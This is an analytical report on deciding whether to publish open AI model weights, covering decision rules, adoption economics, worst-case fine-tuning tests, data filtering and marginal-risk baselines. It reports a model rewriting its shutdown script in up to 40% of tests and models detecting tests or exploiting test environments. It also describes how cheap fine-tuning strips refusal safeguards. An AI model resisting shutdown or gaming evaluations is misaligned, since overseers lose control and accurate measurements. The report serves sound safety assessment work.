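Savage instead proposed minimax regret, which chooses the action whose largest shortfall from the best action, or regret, is smallest. If the effects are mild, publishing is best, hosting falls 3 short and withholding falls 10 short. If they are severe, withholding is best, hosting falls 2 short and publishing falls 40 short. The largest regret is 3 for hosting, 10 for withholding and 40 for publishing, so the developer hosts.

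Minimax regret needs no probabilities, and unlike maximin it counts a missed benefit as a loss. This suits a dispute between people who fear a harmful release and people who fear a wasted model, because the calculation includes each side's worst fear. But the rule ignores probabilities even when the developer has them. In this example, a developer following it would choose hosting even if the chance of severe effects were one in a million, and would then almost certainly give up 3 units for nothing. According to Sadler, Giovanni Parmigiani later suggested that minimax regret can also lead people to ignore useful information, which was Savage's complaint about maximin.

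Gray's *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance* shows that adding a third action can also change the ranking of the other two. Suppose the developer adds a fourth option, which is to withhold the model and spend heavily on emergency defences. Its payoff is +9 if the effects are severe and −20 if they are mild. Its largest regret is 30, so the developer won't choose it. But it raises the best payoff in the severe case from 0 to 9, which increases the largest regret of hosting to 11 and leaves that of withholding alone at 10. The developer therefore switches from hosting to withholding alone, even though it rejects the new option. Anyone who can add options can influence the result in this way, so a board that uses the rule should settle the list before it sees the regrets.

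Much of the trouble disappears if the developer compares expert accounts instead of outcomes. Suppose optimistic experts put the chance of severe effects at 1% and pessimistic ones put it at 10%. If the optimists are right, publishing is worth 9.5 and hosting 6.91, so a developer that hosts falls 2.59 short. If the pessimists are right, publishing is worth 5 and hosting 6.1, so a developer that publishes falls 1.1 short. The developer should publish because the largest possible shortfall is smaller. If the pessimists said 15%, publishing could fall 3.15 short, more than hosting could, and the developer should host. This version uses the experts' probabilities without requiring the developer to decide how much to trust each group. It works better than the version based on outcomes when experts give conflicting probabilities. It still gives a lone extremist a great deal of influence, so the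 developer has to decide which accounts are credible enough to include.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

A developer can also set a limit before it has any results. Its board might agree to publish only if the estimated chance of severe effects is below 7%, which is the expected-value calculation done early and written down. This helps because the people setting the limit don't yet know whether it will delay a product they have spent a year building. An outsider can check whether they kept to it, and the testing team knows what it has to find out. Developers will often put the limit on something they can test, such as performance on a hacking exercise, because nobody can measure the chance of severe effects directly.

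A fixed limit can become wrong because the right limit depends on how much a delay reduces the benefits of release. The 7% limit assumes that a year's delay reduces the payoff by 3 units in the mild case. If the reduction is only 1 unit, hosting has a payoff of +9 and the limit should fall to about 2.6%. If it is 6 units, perhaps because researchers urgently need the weights, the limit should rise to about 14%. The range of an estimate can also include the limit, and a team that wants to publish will be tempted to argue an estimate of 9% down to 6%. The limit therefore needs a date or an event that triggers its revision, and someone outside the release team needs to make the estimate.

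Thresholds can also conflict with other promises. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that no company should be allowed to run more than about a 1% existential risk per month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) examines whether a laboratory could keep to such a ceiling and also meet a deadline. In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research would have to halve the risk 5.8 times. That would take about 17 months with all the laboratory's computing power on safety. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may run 12 months late, so the deadline is 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed, it alone would take more than 30 months, and the laboratory would have to either exceed the ceiling or miss the deadline.

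Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan took the figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they illustrate the problem rather than forecast an outcome. But a developer makes the same kind of double promise when it tells safety researchers that it won't release the weights if the risk is above a certain level, and tells customers that the weights will be out by June. Unless it knows how quickly it can reduce the risk, it should promise either the risk limit or the date and let the other vary.

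### Learning by waiting

The rules so far assume there will be a chance to learn. Economists who study AI regulation disagree about where that learning comes from, and the answer determines whether uncertainty is a reason to slow down or speed up.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be disastrous. They model a risk-neutral planner who counts everyone's output and damages. Sectors can switch to the new technology one at a time. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's capability. The planner learns only from the passage of time, at the same rate however many sectors have switched, and each year without a disaster slightly lowers the planner's estimate of the risk.

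In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology by then would be stuck. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. A sector should switch once its yearly gain in output exceeds the expected yearly loss, which is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance of being stuck, times the cost of being stuck. At the start, the product of the two chances is 0.5%. The safest sectors switch first and the most dangerous ones last. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

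Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a technology offering faster growth should spread more slowly, because faster growth also makes the eventual damage grow faster. It also gives the distant future more weight in the calculation, so a short delay matters relatively little. The size of the effect depends heavily on their choice of a 4% annual discount rate, barely above the 3.8% growth rate, which makes the harm from being stuck enormous. For a sector in the middle of their range, the loss from being stuck from the outset is about 193 years' worth of output at 2.6% growth and about 1,050 at 3.8%. They also find that sectors where the damage is smaller than the benefit should instead adopt sooner if the technology grows faster.

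The 40 and 60 years describe a whole economy switching to a new technology, so they are of little use for deciding how long to hold back one model when similar ones are available. As in the economy-wide case, though, delaying a release has value when time alone reveals the danger, the step is hard to reverse and the possible harm exceeds the benefit.

### Learning by doing

Joshua Gans (2024) replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that people often discover a technology's harms only by using it. Gans replaces Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls "lab learning", with learning by doing. His model has two periods and one planner, who doesn't know whether AI is harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, from zero with no adoption to certainty with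 full adoption.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and also a harm of 4 per period if AI is harmful. Suppose too that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. These numbers give the following best levels of adoption in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No chance to learn | Learning by doing, adoption reversible | Learning by doing, adoption irreversible |
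|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At a 30% chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. The planner then keeps AI if it proves harmless, which is 70% likely, and drops it otherwise, for an average gain of 0.63 in the second period after discounting. With these numbers, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below about 39%, whereas a planner who could not learn would refuse above 25%.

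Irreversibility removes most of this advantage, because a planner who discovers the harm cannot undo it. The chance to learn then makes optimists more cautious and pessimists more willing to adopt. At 20%, a planner who would otherwise adopt fully adopts in only part of the economy, in case the news is bad. At 26%, a planner who would otherwise refuse adopts in about half the economy to learn about the harm. At 30%, the experiment is no longer worth the permanent harm it could cause.

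Hosting and publishing fall in different columns of this table. A developer can shut down a hosted service, so Gans's argument for speed applies fairly directly to hosting. If only real use will reveal the problems, the developer should release the hosted model soon. Publishing weights is irreversible and cannot be done at a partial level such as 47%. The argument for experimenting is therefore much weaker for publishing, and it is weakest when the developer can learn the same thing from hosted use.

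Fisher and Hanemann addressed this dispute nearly 40 years earlier, in the context of land development. They agreed that the case for some development is stronger if only development can produce the information. They then asked whether that is true in a given case, and how much development is needed. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but a few exploratory wells are enough. Biologists can find out whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses by studying them where they grow, without clearing the forest.

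A developer can ask the same questions about each of its uncertainties. It can find out whether retraining makes the model dangerous by retraining it in-house. It can learn how ordinary people use and misuse the model by hosting it. It probably can't learn in advance how thousands of strangers will modify the weights and combine them with other software, and an open release would produce information about this that nothing else does. Gans makes the related point that people's behaviour may change after adoption in ways that laboratory tests miss. For these questions, the developer can often watch what happens to a comparable model that someone else has already published.

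### Quotas and speed limits

Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans all assume the planner has the same information as everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the regulator knows less than the company. The company learns privately as it develops a technology, it wants to go further than the regulator would at the same level of confidence, and development can't be undone. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that guarantees the regulator the best result, whatever the company learns and however quickly it does so.

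*Robust Technology Regulation* recommends a fixed fee to take part, no further charge as development proceeds, and a hard quota that the company may not exceed. Below the quota, the company should be free to respond to what it learns. If it finds bad news and wants to stop, the regulator, being more cautious, would want it to stop too, so a tax or subsidy that interfered with the decision could only do harm. If the company wants to continue, it may be very confident, in which case the regulator would agree, or only just confident enough to suit its own appetite for risk. The regulator can't tell which, so the quota doesn't depend on the company's optimism. Without a hard quota, the regulator's losses in the worst case can be unlimited. The regulator can raise or lower the quota if what it learns changes its own beliefs.

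*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends this to cases where people learn both by scaling a technology up and by letting time pass. The best guarantee then comes from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the technology may scale in each period and is adjusted as the regulator learns. A company may go slower than the limit without penalty. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when it does, society does at least as well as if the regulator set the pace directly, because a company more willing to take risks than society is will slow down only for reasons that society shares. Among the policies that offer the best guarantee, only the speed limit is "time-consistent", meaning that the regulator never reaches a point where it would do better to abandon it.

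Both results assume that the technology is either beneficial or harmful, with nothing in between, that nobody can scale it back, and that everyone starts from an agreed probability that it is harmful. The guarantee covers uncertainty about what the company will learn, but setting the cap still requires the disputed probability. Experts who put the risk at 1% and at 10% could agree that a cap is the right kind of rule and still disagree about its level. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the level, and who should enforce it, to democratic debate. They also think the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them has taught people a great deal.

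### When a company applies a regulator's rule to itself

These four models are meant for a decision-maker who weighs every benefit and harm to society and can slow down a whole industry or economy. A company can't automatically do either, so the advice for a company differs in several ways.

The company's payoffs differ from society's. Suppose the developer in the first table would get all the benefits but bear only a quarter of any harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation. Publishing would then be worth +10 or −10 to it and hosting +7 or −0.5, so it would prefer to publish until the chance of severe effects reached 24%, instead of 7%. This is why Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms adopt too fast. A developer can also be too reluctant to release open weights, because it earns little from people who download a model for free. If publishing brings it only 2 of the 10 units of benefit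 while hosting brings it 7, it will keep even a harmless model closed. A company that wants to act as a good regulator would have to fill in the table with everyone's gains and losses, and should expect its commercial staff to give more weight to the figures that favor the company.

A company that holds back slows only itself, whereas a regulator's limit also binds its competitors. If a rival publishes a similar model next month, the harm happens anyway and the company has only lost the benefits. How much withholding delays the harm depends on who has other ways to get the same capability, which is the subject of *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). When many developers each decide alone, there is a further bias towards publication, because only one of them has to publish. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner learns just by waiting, but a company that waits may be learning from rivals who did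 not. If every company waited for the others, nobody would discover the problems that appear only in use.

A regulator acting in society's interests has no reason to abandon Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit later, but a company more willing to take risks does, and the company writes its own limit. Its commitment will be credible only if someone else can see the limit and object when the company changes it.

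Within a large company, however, the board and the product team resemble the regulator and the firm in these models. The team knows more about the AI system, has more to gain from a launch and may be only weakly confident that the system is safe. The board can limit how far the team may widen access before returning with new evidence, and let the team stop or slow down sooner without permission. The board should be wary of raising that limit merely because the team says it is sure, since a team with private knowledge and a product to ship would sound much the same whether its confidence was strong or weak.

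## Testing what the model could do without its safeguards

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can resolve some of its uncertainty about the release by running a worst-case fine-tuning test. It retrains a copy of the model, as a misuser might, to stop refusing harmful requests. In more thorough versions of the test, it also trains the copy to be better at harmful tasks. The developer then measures what the copy can do and keeps it in-house.

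### Why refusal rates mislead

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the danger by counting how many unsafe requests a model refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures only the released version, which a misuser can change. In their tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the researchers retrained a copy to comply and trained it further in biology, the copy scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

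Refusals matter far more while a model's weights stay on the developer's servers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, much of this difference in refusals would soon disappear.

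A developer also has to decide which potential misusers to imitate in its tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) divides them into four groups. Ordinary users rely on tools made by others, and skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and build software around it. The best-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has an interest in open release. It still recommends judging weights by what the best-resourced group could get the model to do.

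Even a developer worried mainly about amateurs has reason to do this, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for anyone to download. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counts about 7,000 open-weight models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should set a lower danger limit for published weights than for a hosted service. They also cite evidence that the gap between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger.

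### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The fullest published example is the study OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training system, which few real attackers could match.

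The researchers tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models in biology and cybersecurity. They first made a copy that complied with almost every unsafe request and kept the model's general ability. Starting from the same model, they trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises, in which the solver must break into a program to find hidden text. OpenAI also tracks whether its models could improve themselves, but the researchers did not test this because gpt-oss was far from the dangerous level and a little fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it there.

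They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology, they also compared them with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger protections. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

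| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| Biology: four tests run by OpenAI | One point ahead on one test, behind on the other three |
| Biology: four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | About level on average |
| Hacking: professional-level exercises | Three points behind |
| Hacking: five simulated company networks | Both failed completely unless given hints |

OpenAI's own tests, taken together, therefore support the claim that the retrained model stayed below o3, but SecureBio's tests support it less clearly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that SecureBio tried the model by hand and on longer design tasks, and found it below o3 in reliability and depth.

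Extra training helped the model in biology but made little difference in hacking. The original model had never refused a hacking task in these tests, so removing refusals didn't help. Most of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up on promising approaches, which are general weaknesses that training in hacking doesn't fix. Later models have fewer of these weaknesses. By late 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro could complete one of AISI's simulated attacks without help, so developers publishing a model now can't rely much on OpenAI's reassuring result from 2025.

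The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, though by small margins. OpenAI did not retrain the other three, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become and overestimated gpt-oss's lead. This error would favour caution because it overstates marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already get.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain, even after retraining. According to Wallace and colleagues, the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The tests support the comparison with other open models better than they support the claim that gpt-oss was safe in absolute terms, because that claim depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold for High.

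### METR's review

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. In response, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' scores. ProtocolQA tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI also added training material on this skill, where the model was furthest from expert level. METR counts five of the urgent recommendations as carried out and one as partly addressed. Of all 17, OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while the total in METR's table is eight.

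The partly addressed recommendation asked for clear criteria for High. METR pressed for them because the earlier o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model's classification could therefore depend on that one test, and outsiders could not tell whether a model that passed it would count as High. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not publish them or show them to METR. Nobody outside the company can say how close the retrained gpt-oss came to those thresholds, or confirm that they stayed the same while the results came in. METR suggests that a developer could share its thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each round of testing.

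OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change. The review is good evidence that OpenAI took the method seriously, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to release the weights.

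### How other developers test

Few developers have gone as far. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it before release the way an attacker would. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research institute RAND, proposed four standards for testing open-weight models. They checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against these standards. One met all four, and most met none.

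Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a worst-case test on Inkling and Inkling-Small, the open-weight models it released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of evidence. The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge, misuse with tools, and harmful requests in 17 languages, mixed with harmless requests that resemble them. Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and FAR.AI examined hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. For the worst-case test, the company retrained both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of dangerous abilities.

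The retrained models remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, and published it. Its retraining test was milder than OpenAI's, since the company describes removing refusals but no further training in biology or hacking. This difference would matter more for a model near the frontier, and the company says its approach will have to change as its models get closer. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit, which test scores don't measure.

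Another kind of test removes the hosted service's protections without changing the weights. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the August version of DeepSeek's main model with and without additional guardrails. DeepSeek paid for the work, but it agreed to the fee in advance and had no say in the design or the findings.

In tests of whether the model would accept being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. When testers kept adapting their attempts to get around the model's safety training, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but someone who downloads the weights gets none of that improvement.

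Concordia AI also found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests. The testers used only DeepSeek's API and never altered the weights, so the results show what the model does when a service stops filtering requests and answers, not what it could do after retraining. A worst-case test could well have produced higher scores.

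The evaluation also appeared about three months after the version it covers, too late to influence DeepSeek's decision to publish that version. Practice in China may be changing. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent had two outside firms test its Hy4 model before release. DeepSeek's new policy requires tests without guardrails before the company publishes weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

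### Safeguards that survive publication

A model keeps its refusal training when its weights are released, but that training is fragile. Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken it. Researchers have tried to build stronger protections into open models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites work that reversed those protections with fewer than 100 training examples.

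Filtering the training data has a better record. A model acquires most of its core knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training. That knowledge is hard to remove later, so developers filter out hazardous documents beforehand. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that fine-tuning was more than ten times less effective at teaching hazardous abilities to the filtered model than to models protected after pretraining. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, add that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Tse and colleagues cite further studies in which filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

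OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction, and found similar biology scores. Half of a dataset may still be enough to learn from, so this is a weak test of thorough filtering, but it shows that a developer cannot assume its filter has worked without checking.

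Filtering also limits only what the model knows, and users can give it more information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when they supplied a relevant paper or textbook. Someone misusing the model might do the same with a web search tool. However, Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model without the background knowledge may also search badly. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

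The benefit of filtering probably depends on the subject. It seems to work for broad scientific fields and less well for niche topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. Thinking Machines suggests that biology suits filtering because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of particular experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents. It concedes that a model with strong general reasoning might work out some of these findings again. Hacking is harder to filter because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge, so removing it would also make the model worse at protecting software.

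A developer can't add data filtering to a finished model without repeating pretraining. If it may want to publish the weights, it has to decide on filtering before training starts, when it knows least about how capable the model will be.

Methods applied after pretraining would be more convenient, and researchers have proposed many. Some try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and others train it to resist later fine-tuning. Their inventors often report that these defences survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack them, most fail within dozens of fine-tuning steps and the best last several hundred. The more durable defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also reports that simple attacks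 can defeat such defences. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of attack so that such claims can be compared.

Even thousands of steps may be a low barrier, including for filtered models. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they consider it unclear whether finding suitable training data would delay an attacker. If an attack costs very little to begin with, making a model ten times more resistant can still leave it cheap to attack. A developer should therefore include its strongest safeguard in the worst-case test and try to defeat it, instead of subtracting an assumed amount of protection from the result.

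### How much a passed test should reassure

The more often a test would catch a dangerous model, the more a pass should lower the estimated chance of severe effects. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% chance, will publish only below 7%, the limit in the earlier example, and uses a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test would catch 80% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%, and the developer should publish. If it would catch only 20%, as a count of refusals might, a pass lowers the chance to 0.08/0.98, or about 8%, and the developer should keep the model hosted. A developer who starts at 20% would need a test that catches about 70% of dangerous models for a pass to bring the chance down to the limit.

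Nobody knows these detection rates for real tests, but there are several reasons to keep the estimate modest. One is that the tools used with a model keep improving after its weights are published. OpenAI describes its hacking scores as probable lower bounds, because better software for planning and using tools could raise them considerably. Wallace and colleagues used fairly basic tools and small training sets with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional hacking exercises given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts could expose an attacker on a live network, but someone searching public code for flaws could make them unnoticed.

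Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the training data, methods, tools or form of release change materially. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer change the release in response to a bad result, so it needs to leave a margin for later improvements when it first sets the limit.

Some actors will also have more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined in its test, and METR was not asked to consider a larger budget. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might intend no harm, but anyone could use those weights. A government could spend far more than the start-up, although it could probably also build its own model.

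Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Concordia AI checked its logs and found that this happened often on some standard tests, including those on shutdown. It advises caution with those results, which include the 40% and 12% figures. A model might behave better because it detects a test, or worse because it treats the shutdown as an exercise with nothing at stake. The model also tended to search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, which can inflate a capability score. OpenAI's approach is less vulnerable to a model that hides its ability, because the retraining rewards success on the dangerous tasks themselves.

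A reassuring result applies only to the dangers that the developer tested. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for biology and hacking, so its results don't show how persuasive the model could become if trained for persuasion. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps, such as correcting a faulty laboratory procedure. A model that fails them probably can't guide a novice through the real work, but one that does well might still be of little practical help. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate further before deciding that the weights can never be published.

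## Comparing the release with what others can already get

A worst-case fine-tuning test measures what a misuser could do with a model. The misuser could do some of this anyway with a rival's model or another tool, such as a search engine, so withholding the model prevents only the rest. This added risk is called the release's marginal risk. Thinking Machines reasoned this way when it published Inkling.

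### How to assess marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for assessing marginal risk. It adapts threat modelling, which computer-security teams use to work out who might attack a system and how. The table shows the paper's two worked examples, from February 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
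|---|---|---|
| Name the threat and the actor | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have free automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping programs already do this, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| Describe existing defences | Layered security, defenders' own scans, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take images down |
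| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Open models have produced vast numbers of images, and non-experts can use them |
| Ask how easily defenders can adapt | Fairly easily, since AI also helps them find flaws | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone |
| State assumptions and uncertainty | Defenders keep their access to the best tools and use them | Misuse of models already released will continue |
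| Verdict | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about software flaws is out of date, because by late 2026 an open-weight model could complete an attack on a simulated company network without help. But they had stated their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, so a later analyst can see which part of the work to redo. A developer's own assessment will also become outdated, so it needs a date.

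Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those studies could still be right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased it. For example, a language model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but that information is also on the internet. Someone who skips the step on existing risk will attribute all of it to the model.

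How much a model adds depends on the actor as much as on the threat. A model that explains how to exploit a known software flaw adds almost nothing for an intelligence agency but may add a great deal for a teenager. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) suggests describing each actor by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to write these descriptions before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise, a team that wants to release the model can wait for the results and then pick an actor for whom it adds little.

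A developer can't decide whether to publish using this method alone. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of not releasing, and that it covers only threats people have already thought of.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is what the developer assumes people could use if it withheld the model. Suppose a retrained model scores 55 out of 100 on a test of some dangerous skill. People with only a search engine and textbooks score 20, and the best open-weight model scores 40. The best hosted model scores 60 when its owner turns off its safeguards, but testers posing as ordinary customers can get it to score only 45.

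| What the baseline includes | Best score without the release | Points the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 20 | 35 |
| Open-weight models as well | 40 | 15 |
| Hosted models as well, with safeguards on | 45 | 10 |
| Hosted models as well, with safeguards off | 60 | 0 |

For most actors, the developer should use the third row, even though a developer that wants to publish may prefer the last one. Using the third row means testing how much of a hosted model's ability a determined customer can extract. The last row describes only an actor who has stolen the weights or has help from an insider, because customers never get the hosted model in that state. The comparison should still include hosted models, because people do get past their safeguards, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. The third-row figure can fall later if the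 hosted model's owner repairs a weak safeguard or withdraws the model, and the published weights would then add 15 points instead of 10.

The release of gpt-oss shows the same effect with real scores. In biology, a retrained version of the model slightly beat the other open-weight models but mostly trailed the closed o3. Zhang cites a test of practical laboratory knowledge on which it trailed o3 by only 1.2 percentage points. The release added a little to what people could download. Because o3's weights stayed on OpenAI's servers, someone who counted o3 as freely available would wrongly conclude that the release added nothing.

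The first row of the table shows how far AI as a whole has raised the danger. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the baseline for this comparison "pre-AI" and one that includes the most dangerous models already available "post-AI". It found that AI developers don't consistently say which one they use. A developer should report results against both, because the post-AI figure shows what this release would change and only the pre-AI figure shows the total increase in danger from AI.

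### Pointing to a competitor's model

Some developers go further and treat a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to relax their own. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of these referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

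Meta's framework treated a model as "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, neither of two equally dangerous models would be critical, because a misuser who lacked one could use the other. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine, but courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable.

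The claim that a second dangerous model adds no risk holds only if people who want to misuse AI know that the first model exists and what it can do, and can easily switch to it. The two models must also be no more useful together than separately, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely because models have different strengths. For accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, the claim usually fails because the harm grows with the number of people using unsafe models.

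A developer can partly check whether releasing its model would add risk beyond what a rival's model already poses. If the rival's model needs a rack of servers and the developer's runs on a laptop, publishing adds risk even if the two have identical scores. Checking is easier when the rival's weights are public, because the developer can retrain both models in the same way and compare the results. If the rival's model is closed, the developer has to guess at safeguards it cannot see.

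### When small increases add up

Bengio and colleagues object that successive releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but together add an unacceptable amount. Suppose twelve models are released one after another, each raises the level of risk by 3%, and every developer accepts any increase below 5%. All twelve releases pass, because each developer measures the increase from the level of risk just before its own release. Together, though, they raise the risk by about 43% (1.03^12 ≈ 1.43), and after 24 such releases it would have roughly doubled.

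A developer can also pass such a test by releasing smaller improvements more often. *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, points out that this lowers the marginal risk of each release without slowing the company down. A single model that raised risk by 43% would fail the 5% test, but twelve models that reach the same point in stages would pass. The post adds that the number of developers matters too, because if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total risk rises by about 10%.

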